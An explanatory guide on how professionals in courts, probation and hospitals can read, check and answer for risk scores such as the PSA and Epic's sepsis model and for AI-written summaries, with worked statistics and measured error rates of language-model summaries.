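# Professional judgement with AI summaries and risk scores: how to read, check, follow, override and answer for them

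## What risk scores and AI summaries are, and who decides with them

Risk scores and AI summaries are two kinds of computer output that professionals read before they decide something about a person. A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a defined outcome is for one person, such as a defendant missing a court date or a patient deteriorating overnight. A formula computes it from recorded data such as age, past convictions or blood pressure. An AI summary is new text that a language model writes to represent a longer source record, such as a hospital chart, hearing transcript, case file or judgment. Doctors, judges, lawyers, social workers and caseworkers increasingly read the score or summary before the source record, and sometimes instead of it.

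Risk scores are older than AI summaries. Probation officers in England and Wales have used a scoring tool since 2002, and some tools used elsewhere date from the 1990s. Language models good enough to summarise a case file reached ordinary offices only in the last few years, so professionals have had much less time to learn how summaries go wrong.

### How a risk score is made

People who build a risk score start with past cases whose outcomes they know. They choose which outcome to predict, select the recorded facts that might bear on it, and estimate how strongly each fact correlates with it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the result as f(X), where X is the recorded facts about a person and f is the rule that turns them into a prediction of the outcome, Y.

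A court wants to know whether someone will offend again, but no database records every offence. Databases record arrests, convictions and missed hearings, so risk tools predict those. An arrest depends on where the police are looking as well as on what a person did. In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate in England and Wales, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) warn that a tool trained on such records may give Black and minority ethnic people higher scores regardless of how they behave.

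The rule f can be very simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding on release before trial, has nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for measuring how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They then rounded the odds ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easier, so a factor that roughly doubles the odds is worth two points. The owner of COMPAS, a commercial tool, publishes little about how it works, but outside reconstructions suggest that it is also a weighted sum. Much of OASys, the probation system of 2002, also appears to be a weighted sum, which applies weights drawn from national data to facts that the officer collects.

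With machine learning, the developer leaves the form of the rule open, fits many versions of f to the past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such tool in use in crime risk assessment. The Pennsylvania parole board used it, and it was a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. Evidence is mixed on whether learned models predict crime better than the older kind. One possible reason is that their advantage is greatest with rich data such as audio or text, while a criminal record provides only a few inputs, such as age, history, pending charges and employment.

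Either way the raw output is a probability, and someone has to divide the probabilities into bands. Suppose a defendant's score corresponds to a 35% chance of missing court. The defendant is high risk if the agency starts its "high" band at 30%, but medium risk if it starts the band at 40%. A lower cut-off puts more people in the high band who would have come to court, and a higher one misses more people who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, and that seems right, since no amount of data can settle how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing. Sensitivity, predictive value and calibration measure how far a score or band should be trusted.

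Many tools also attach a recommendation, an action the tool proposes, such as "Release with text-message reminders." This recommendation rests on a policy as well as on the prediction of 35%.

A judge has information that the score lacks, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. But a judge can also be swayed by things a formula ignores, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. So there is good reason to let a person decide with the score in hand, but departing from the score may not improve the decision.

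### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To produce a summary, the software gives the model the source record, or passages from it, with an instruction such as "summarise this interview for a caseworker". The model computes how probable each possible next word is, given all the text before it. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a signal to stop.

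Generating text this way does not include checking the finished sentence against the record, although a developer can add that check as a separate step. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, says that public chatbots "generate new text" and that the most likely combination of words is "not necessarily the most accurate answer". A model given the case file still works by prediction, but it is more likely to be accurate than a chatbot that relies on its training alone, because its predictions are based partly on what the file contains.

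An extract, unlike a summary, shows the reader the stored text itself. For example, nDelius, the case management system that probation officers use in England and Wales, has a search function built on a language model. It finds earlier case notes by meaning, even when their wording or spelling differs from the query, and the officer then reads the original note. The search can miss something, but it cannot show the officer a statement that is not in the file. A summary can leave out what is in the file and also state what is not. It can also merge two events into one, or shorten "no chest pain since March" to "no chest pain". Summarising the same file twice may produce two different summaries, whereas the same inputs always give the same PSA score.

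The vocabulary for what can go wrong, and for what people do about it, is fairly settled.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (often "hallucination") | A statement in AI output that the source record does not support | A discharge summary lists a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the chart. |
| Omission | A fact that matters to the decision, is in the source record and is missing from the summary | An interview summary leaves out the applicant's account of a second arrest. |
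| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output without the scrutiny other evidence would get | An officer who would question a colleague's "low risk" accepts the same label from the software. |
| Override | A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation | A judge releases a defendant although the tool recommended detention. |
| Human oversight | An arrangement in which a person must review AI output or take the final decision | A tribunal requires the judge to approve each AI summary before relying on it. |

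Checking means comparing AI output with the source record, or with another independent source, before relying on it.

### How common the tools are

The most reliable figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 active federal judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). The sample included bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, just over 61% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

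Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Fewer judges used AI to condense material. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 7.3% of those surveyed (about eight judges) used it to summarise text or audio, and 5.5% (about six) used it to prepare case timelines. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them.

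These numbers are uncertain because the margin of error is about nine percentage points and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Some answers also conflict. About 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those judges had reported using a listed tool a few questions earlier, three of them weekly. Use by others in chambers is even less clear. Some 40% of judges said that their staff used AI for legal research, but several did not know what their staff did, and 24.1% had no official policy. One judge described a clerk who tested an AI tool by asking it for a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Even judges who never use AI tools themselves may be reading memos that began as AI summaries.

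Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, is one example of a regular user. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Rodriguez usually starts preparing for a hearing by feeding the filings into an AI tool, which returns a timeline of the case and the claims on each side. A law clerk would need between half an hour and an hour to produce the timeline. After deciding a case in a familiar area of law, Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft the ruling too.

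Britain's immigration tribunals have taken a more centralised approach. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges there have official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and receive training in it. The training materials encourage them to generate case outlines, an index of the evidence and a summary of the parties' bundles with a timeline. Copilot can also list the issues in dispute and use the list to fill in a template for the decision. Judges may not use it for analysis, but they may have it comment on how fully a decision deals with the evidence and submissions. The courts service describes the tool more narrowly, saying it focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate.

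The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Listing the disputed issues also seems close to analysis, because a judge may never make a finding on an issue that is missing from the list. It is not clear how many judges work this way, but they are under pressure. Asylum appeals waiting for a decision stood at 104,400, nearly double the figure a year before. The Home Office, whose refusals these judges review, gives its caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews. Legal Futures reported that a tax judge in a different tribunal disclosed using Copilot mainly to summarise documents, and treated the summaries only as a first draft.

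The volume is far larger in probation. Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry of Justice built to transcribe and summarise meetings, summarised more than 800,000 of them between 7 October 2025 and 2 June 2026, or over 3,300 a day. It reportedly halved the time staff spent on note-taking. It is unclear whether that figure allows for the time needed to check the notes, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues caution that careful checking can add to the workload the tool is supposed to cut. They also question the assumption that an officer freed from note-taking will build a better relationship with the person on probation, since taking notes by hand may be part of how the officer engages.

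Hospitals have long used scores at the bedside. The National Early Warning Score, standard in British hospitals, gives points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse and a few other signs, and a high total means the patient needs urgent review. More recently, suppliers of electronic records have begun to offer summaries of a patient's chart, written by a language model, which a doctor can read before a clinic appointment or when taking over a ward. These summaries are attractive because, in the chart of a patient with several chronic illnesses, years of notes by dozens of people repeat and contradict one another.

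### Who answers for the decision

Judges remain formally responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026, AI may support judicial decision-making but not replace it. Its central rule, as quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, is that the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable". The statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's assessment of the evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The 2025 guidance states that judges "must always read the underlying documents."

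A summary can affect a case without deciding anything. If the summary of an evidence bundle leaves out a medical report, it can still read fluently, and the judge can discover the gap only by checking the bundle. A judge who follows the guidance and reads the whole bundle may find the report but saves much less time, and saving time is a large part of why courts want the tool. A risk band also omits information, though on a smaller scale. The word "high" on a form leaves out both the 35% behind it and the cut-off that someone chose.

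Professionals also do not always control where the summarising happens. The Leveson Review, which independently reviewed the criminal courts in England and Wales, recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to help prepare case files and summaries. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that this could change how much information reaches a probation officer writing a report for the sentencing court. The officer might read every page supplied and still miss what an earlier summary left out, and the judge who relies on the officer's report would be one step further from the original evidence.

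If a decision made with one of these tools does harm, the practitioner might answer for following the tool, the organisation for deploying it, or the developer for its design. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues do not settle who should answer, and they judge the lines of responsibility "currently underdeveloped" in many AI projects. Probation staff may have to defend to a court an output they cannot fully explain.

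## Reading a risk score

To defend a risk score, a practitioner needs to know what the number refers to, but not every step of the formula. The five things to ask, in order, are what outcome the tool predicts, over what period, for which population, how closely the predicted risks match what happens, and where someone set the threshold for action.

### What the number refers to

A tool's name is a poor guide to the outcome it predicts. Many American hospitals, for example, run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. There is no single test for sepsis, so anyone who builds or checks such a tool must choose a rule for deciding from the records who had it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three accepted rules to the same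 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under the rule most common in research, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, compared with 2.0% under the public health rule and 1.2% under a rule based on federal quality reporting.

The period a risk score covers matters because a 10% risk over the next four hours and a 10% risk over a whole hospital stay call for different responses. Some tools have no fixed period. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American bail tool, covers the time until the defendant's case ends, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). A defendant whose case moves slowly therefore has more time to miss a hearing.

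A formula that predicts well for one population may predict badly for another. The PSA's designers did not intend it for people charged with an offence committed in custody. The most widely used sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

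A score is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 defendants a 35% chance of missing court, about 35 of them will miss it. In symbols, P(outcome | predicted risk = p) = p, for every value of p. A score between 0 and 100 may not be a percentage risk. For example, Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from Epic's revised model does not mean a 60% risk.

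A common way to measure calibration is to sort people into groups by score, find the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For Epic's revised model, the average gap was five percentage points (0.05) under the research definition of sepsis. That is large compared with the share of visits that involved sepsis, which was only 2.9%.

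Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If a developer halved every risk predicted by a well-calibrated tool, the AUC would stay the same, but the tool would no longer be well calibrated.

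The threshold is the cut-off for a risk band or, in a hospital, the score at which the software sounds an alert.

### A sepsis alert, worked through

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range.

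Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, a base rate of 6.6%. The model alerted in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 (true positives, TP) | 6,128 (false positives, FP) | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 (false negatives, FN) | 29,775 (true negatives, TN) | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

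Four standard measures come from these counts.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | TP / (TP + FN) | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that had no alert | TN / (TN + FP) | 83% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that were true | TP / (TP + FP) | 12% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of stays with no alert that had no sepsis | TN / (TN + FN) | 95% |

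A doctor who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. It was only 12.1%, but an alert still carried some information, since the risk of sepsis across all stays was 6.6%. The negative predictive value was 95%, but more than 93% of stays involved no sepsis anyway, and the risk for a patient without an alert was still 5.4%.

The base rate enters the calculation directly:

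PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of alerts would be true on a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and about 33% on one where 20% do. A doctor therefore cannot judge how far to trust an alert from a vendor's sensitivity and specificity figures alone.

An alert also adds little if staff have already acted. Only 183 of the 843 true alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find each such patient. Epic defended the model by saying that staff might otherwise have missed these 183 patients. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also objected that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team screening broadly, and that ward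 doctors and nurses should have a higher one.

That is partly fair, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts. But it could not have caught more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was only 0.63. Epic's own analysis had been more favourable, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the study's authors called that definition imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

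### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

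| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were true. Most of the new model's alerts were still false, and its scores can't be interpreted the same way at every hospital. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer there.

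The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

A risk score's measured performance also depends heavily on what one counts as a prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, using the version of the model without local retraining and a threshold of 25. When they counted each stay once, 14.5% of alerts were true. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV). The number of false alerts for each true one is (1 − PPV) / PPV,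 here about six.

But the software keeps producing scores throughout a stay, and staff must respond to each alert. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, only 4% of alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by stay leaves out false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Most patients without sepsis also leave within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

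Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. The four-system study recommends this, but in the Boston data muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. An early false alert could suppress a later true one.

The Boston figures also show why it is unsafe to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Alerts were right less often for patients over 69 than for those under 34 (13.7% against 22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), which should have made those alerts right more often. At the same threshold, the model flagged nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger patients without it.

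### When groups have different base rates

Base rates are also central to a long argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues recount in *The Intuitive-Override Model* that the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates for Black and white defendants and reported racial bias. Other researchers then tested whether a given score meant the same risk for both groups, and found no bias. Both findings can be true. Chouldechova showed that no tool could pass every such test on these data, because the two groups had different rates of rearrest.

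A made-up example shows why. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it labels as high risk 60% of the people whom police later rearrest, and 60% of the people it labels high risk are rearrested. If police rearrest 200 people in the first group, the tool wrongly labels 80 of the other 800, or 10%. If police rearrest 400 in the second, it wrongly labels 160 of the other 600, or 27%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who is not rearrested is more than twice as likely to receive it in the second. Statistics can't determine whether a court should prefer equally reliable labels or equal error rates among people who are not rearrested.

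### The Public Safety Assessment

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA in 2013. It produces three scores, for the risk of a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and a citation or summons counts as an arrest. The table follows *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts using the tool.

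| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | Only with a current violent offence |
| Current violent offence | | | Yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanour or felony conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed hearing in past two years | Yes | Yes | |
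| Missed hearing more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

The new-arrest score treats misdemeanour and felony convictions as separate factors, which brings the number of factors to nine. Software adds up the points for each outcome. It converts the totals for missed hearings and new arrests to scales from 1 to 6, where a higher number means higher risk, and the violence score to a flag that is either present or absent. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or merge them into one. Staff must also show the judge the result for each factor, so that the judge can see why a score is high.

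Each area writes a separate policy, called a Release Conditions Matrix, that turns the scores into a recommendation. It has a grid that matches each pair of scores to a release level, and a list of the conditions at each level, such as reminders of court dates or monthly check-ins. In a leaflet for Fresno County, California, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a defendant who scores 1 for missed hearings and 2 for new arrests is released on a promise to return. One who scores 5 and 6 is released under the supervision of pretrial services.

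Courts that adopted the PSA early used a different framework that could recommend detention. The tool's owner replaced it in 2018. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* explains that the new matrix applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. The same defendant, with the same scores, could therefore have faced a recommendation of detention under the old framework and supervised release under the new one. *Responsible Use of the PSA* also urges courts to remove recommendations of detention or money bail. It objects to automatic increases for serious charges, and to colouring the high-scoring squares red or orange, since most people in those squares return to court and stay out of trouble. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, has since tested how giving judges the PSA affects their decisions.

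### Same predictions, new recommendations

Courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to measure what a recommendation adds to a prediction. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its judges were already receiving risk levels from the state's own tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, when a new law took effect in June 2011. The tool gave each defendant up to 24 points, and a pretrial officer told the judge by phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The law did not change the scoring. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

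Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation under a new law, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. The recommendation raised that rate by 15 percentage points, or about half. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

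Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, who differ little in predicted risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the gap was 13.7 percentage points. The increase of 7.6 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation, compared with a baseline of 16% for defendants just above the line.

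The main reason to doubt this result is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there hardly changed after the law. The figures implied that judges already consulted the level in about 81% of cases before the law, and adjusting for the rest reduced the estimate only from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

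Why would judges respond to a recommendation that contains no new information about the defendant? Albright suggests that it changes who takes the blame. In a simple model, a judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct if released) × blame for misconduct.

A recommendation to release doesn't change either probability, but it reduces the blame because the judge can point to the legislature if something goes wrong. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because judges who departed from the recommendation also had to give a reason, though a few words were enough. A recommendation from a software company might also influence judges less than one in a state law.

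Setting the line at 14 points was a policy choice. The recommendation therefore covered 90% of defendants, although judges had been releasing only about a third of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a line at 4 points would have matched existing practice. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

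### Three common misreadings

People often treat the recorded outcome that a risk score predicts as the outcome they care about. The Public Safety Assessment predicts arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. But *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, an early leaflet from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, described the score as the likelihood that a released defendant "will commit a new crime" or miss court.

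Health-care risk scores often predict cost as a substitute for medical need. Albright cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a health-care algorithm was less likely to refer Black patients to extra-care programmes than equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

The sepsis studies have a milder form of the problem. Under the research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated cases do not count. An alert might also prompt a doctor to do both, which could make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after they started using the new model, which suggests that this effect was small.

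Another misreading is to count a factor twice. Suppose that a defendant's risk of missing court would be 20% without a recent missed hearing, and that the missed hearing doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, and the risk rises to 33%. If the score already includes the missed hearing and the judge doubles the odds again because of it, they become 4 to 4 and the risk rises to 50%, although nothing in the case justifies the second increase.

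Judges can easily count a fact twice, because the facts they look for are often already in the formula. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three areas that used the PSA. The judges wanted to know about criminal history, past violence and repeated missed hearings, all of which the PSA includes. Some also asked about housing, which it leaves out. Kentucky's tool counted a verified local address, so a judge there who added weight for unstable housing would have been counting it twice. Other facts can affect the score indirectly. The PSA doesn't include addiction, for instance, but it does include missed hearings, which addiction may have caused.

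Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score, then read the higher score as independent support for the diagnosis. When University of Michigan researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions. The revised model did better in the four-system study, where the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

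A group's success rate also cannot show what any one person will do. One judge overlooked this, telling DeMichele and colleagues that data from a million cases "say that this person isn't coming back with another burglary". The Fresno leaflet gives an 89% success rate for people who score 1 for missed hearings, so about 11 in 100 of them miss court, and the score does not show which 11. That rate may not hold elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that an area adopting the PSA will not know its own success rates until it has collected the data.

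A judge who expects a defendant to return to court because similar defendants did is also reasoning from a group, usually a smaller one that nobody has counted, so a score shouldn't be dismissed just because it describes a group. A sensible reader starts from the frequency and then considers what is known about this person that the formula leaves out. Judges say they depart from the PSA for such reasons, including a victim's fear of the defendant.

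### When a language model gives the rating

Professionals can now ask a language model to rate a person's risk directly from a written case history. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a 2025 pilot study, compared human experts with advanced language models on invented forensic cases. Both used the HCR-20V3, a guide to assessing violence risk in which the assessor weighs a set list of factors and then forms an overall judgement. The models' risk ratings were consistently higher than the experts' and agreed more closely with one another. The models put more weight on a person's history and often recommended more intensive management, while the experts put more weight on recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation.

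The study concludes that adding AI analysis to professional judgement could make assessments more consistent, but consistent assessments can still be inaccurate. Several models that all gave too much weight to old convictions, for example, would agree closely and all be wrong. Because the cases were invented, nobody could check the ratings against later behaviour, so the models may have been too harsh or the experts too lenient. Readers can at least compare a "high" from the PSA with what happened to earlier defendants who had the same score, but they can't do this for a language model's "high" until someone tests the model on real cases with known outcomes.

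## Reading an AI summary: what may be missing, invented or reframed

Researchers can test a risk score against what later happened to the people it rated. Testing an AI summary means comparing it with the source record, which a professional who reads only the summary cannot do.

Besides inventing or omitting facts, a model can change the emphasis. It can turn "unable to walk unaided" into "has some mobility needs", which is true but sounds less urgent.

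Some of these faults are easier to see than others. A reader who doubts a fabricated statement can look it up, which is how lawyers and judges catch invented citations. But most fabrications look ordinary, and a reader can't tell from the sentence "Allergic to penicillin" whether it came from the chart. An omission leaves nothing to look up, so a reader will notice a missing allergy only if they expect the summary to mention allergies. Even a line-by-line check can miss changed emphasis, because every line may be true.

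### Error rates from the GPT-4 period

The Home Office has measured errors in its summaries of asylum interviews, but most of the detailed figures come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues ran 18 experiments, mostly with a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each experiment produced notes from 25 transcripts, mainly of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant facts the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

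Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Of the 191, 43% were pure inventions, 30% contradicted a relevant fact, and the rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated.

The omission rate was 3.45%, but it isn't comparable with the 1.47% because it is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Counts per note are clearer, with an average of 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues stress that a fabrication was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major fabrications (84). All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such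 notes.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence in a 40-sentence note carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one fabrication would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

For major fabrications alone, the same calculation gives about 23%.

The errors probably cluster. A model builds on what it has already written, so a wrong drug in the patient's history can turn up again in the treatment plan. Some consultations are also harder to follow than others. The number of errors also depends on the instructions given to the model. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 experiments. With another set of instructions, 25 notes contained three.

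At 1.47% per sentence, a thousand 40-sentence notes would contain about 588 fabrications. About 450 of the notes would have at least one if the fabrications occurred independently, but only 196 would if they always came in threes. So 45% may be too high an estimate of the share of notes with a fabrication, but a reader who finds one has good reason to suspect others in the same note.

Error rates look far worse when counted per summary than per sentence. In an early test, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits; 42% contained a fabrication and 47% left out something relevant. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk et al., 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries. Half analysed errors, with widely varying definitions and methods, and only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

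*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is the fairest early comparison of AI summaries with doctors' own. The researchers took 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco and had GPT-4 Turbo write a discharge summary for each from the patient's notes. Twenty-two doctors then reviewed these alongside the summaries physicians had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

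The model's accounts had more errors than the physicians', an average of 2.91 against 1.82. Most of the gap came from omissions (1.75 against 0.86). Fabrications were no more common in the model's accounts (0.23 against 0.31, a difference that could be chance). Eleven errors in the study could have caused permanent harm, six in the model's accounts and five in the physicians'. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

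Even so, the reviewers gave the two sets similar marks for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5), and found the model's accounts more concise and coherent. This is a concern for anyone who judges a summary by how well it reads. The reviewers rated the potential for harm as low for both sets, though higher for the model's.

### Measurements from 2026

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old, so their error rates are best treated as historical data. More recent results suggest that omission is still the main problem in hospital summaries, while reported fabrication rates vary widely.

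Doctors at Stanford used an AI summary tool in their daily work for ten weeks. Each summary gave the reason for admission in one line, then an overview of the stay and a section on each diagnosis (Stanford University, 2026). Doctors could ignore the tool, but they used its text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%. They judged that about 88% had no potential for harm.

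These doctors were treating the patients, so they were better placed to notice what was missing than a doctor taking over the ward would be. The figures also come from the feedback of busy doctors, who probably missed some errors.

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, avoided that problem by inventing the patients. They built 1,268 hospital records from medical exam questions, so they knew in advance which findings each summary should contain. They then tested ten models on 200 of the patients. They scored the summaries by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the findings in the summary that belong there) with recall (R, the share of the findings that belong there which the summary includes):

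F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.55. Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 0.50 and OpenAI's GPT 5.3 scored 0.49. Newer models have since replaced all three. Park and colleagues conclude that even the best model missed about half of the relevant findings.

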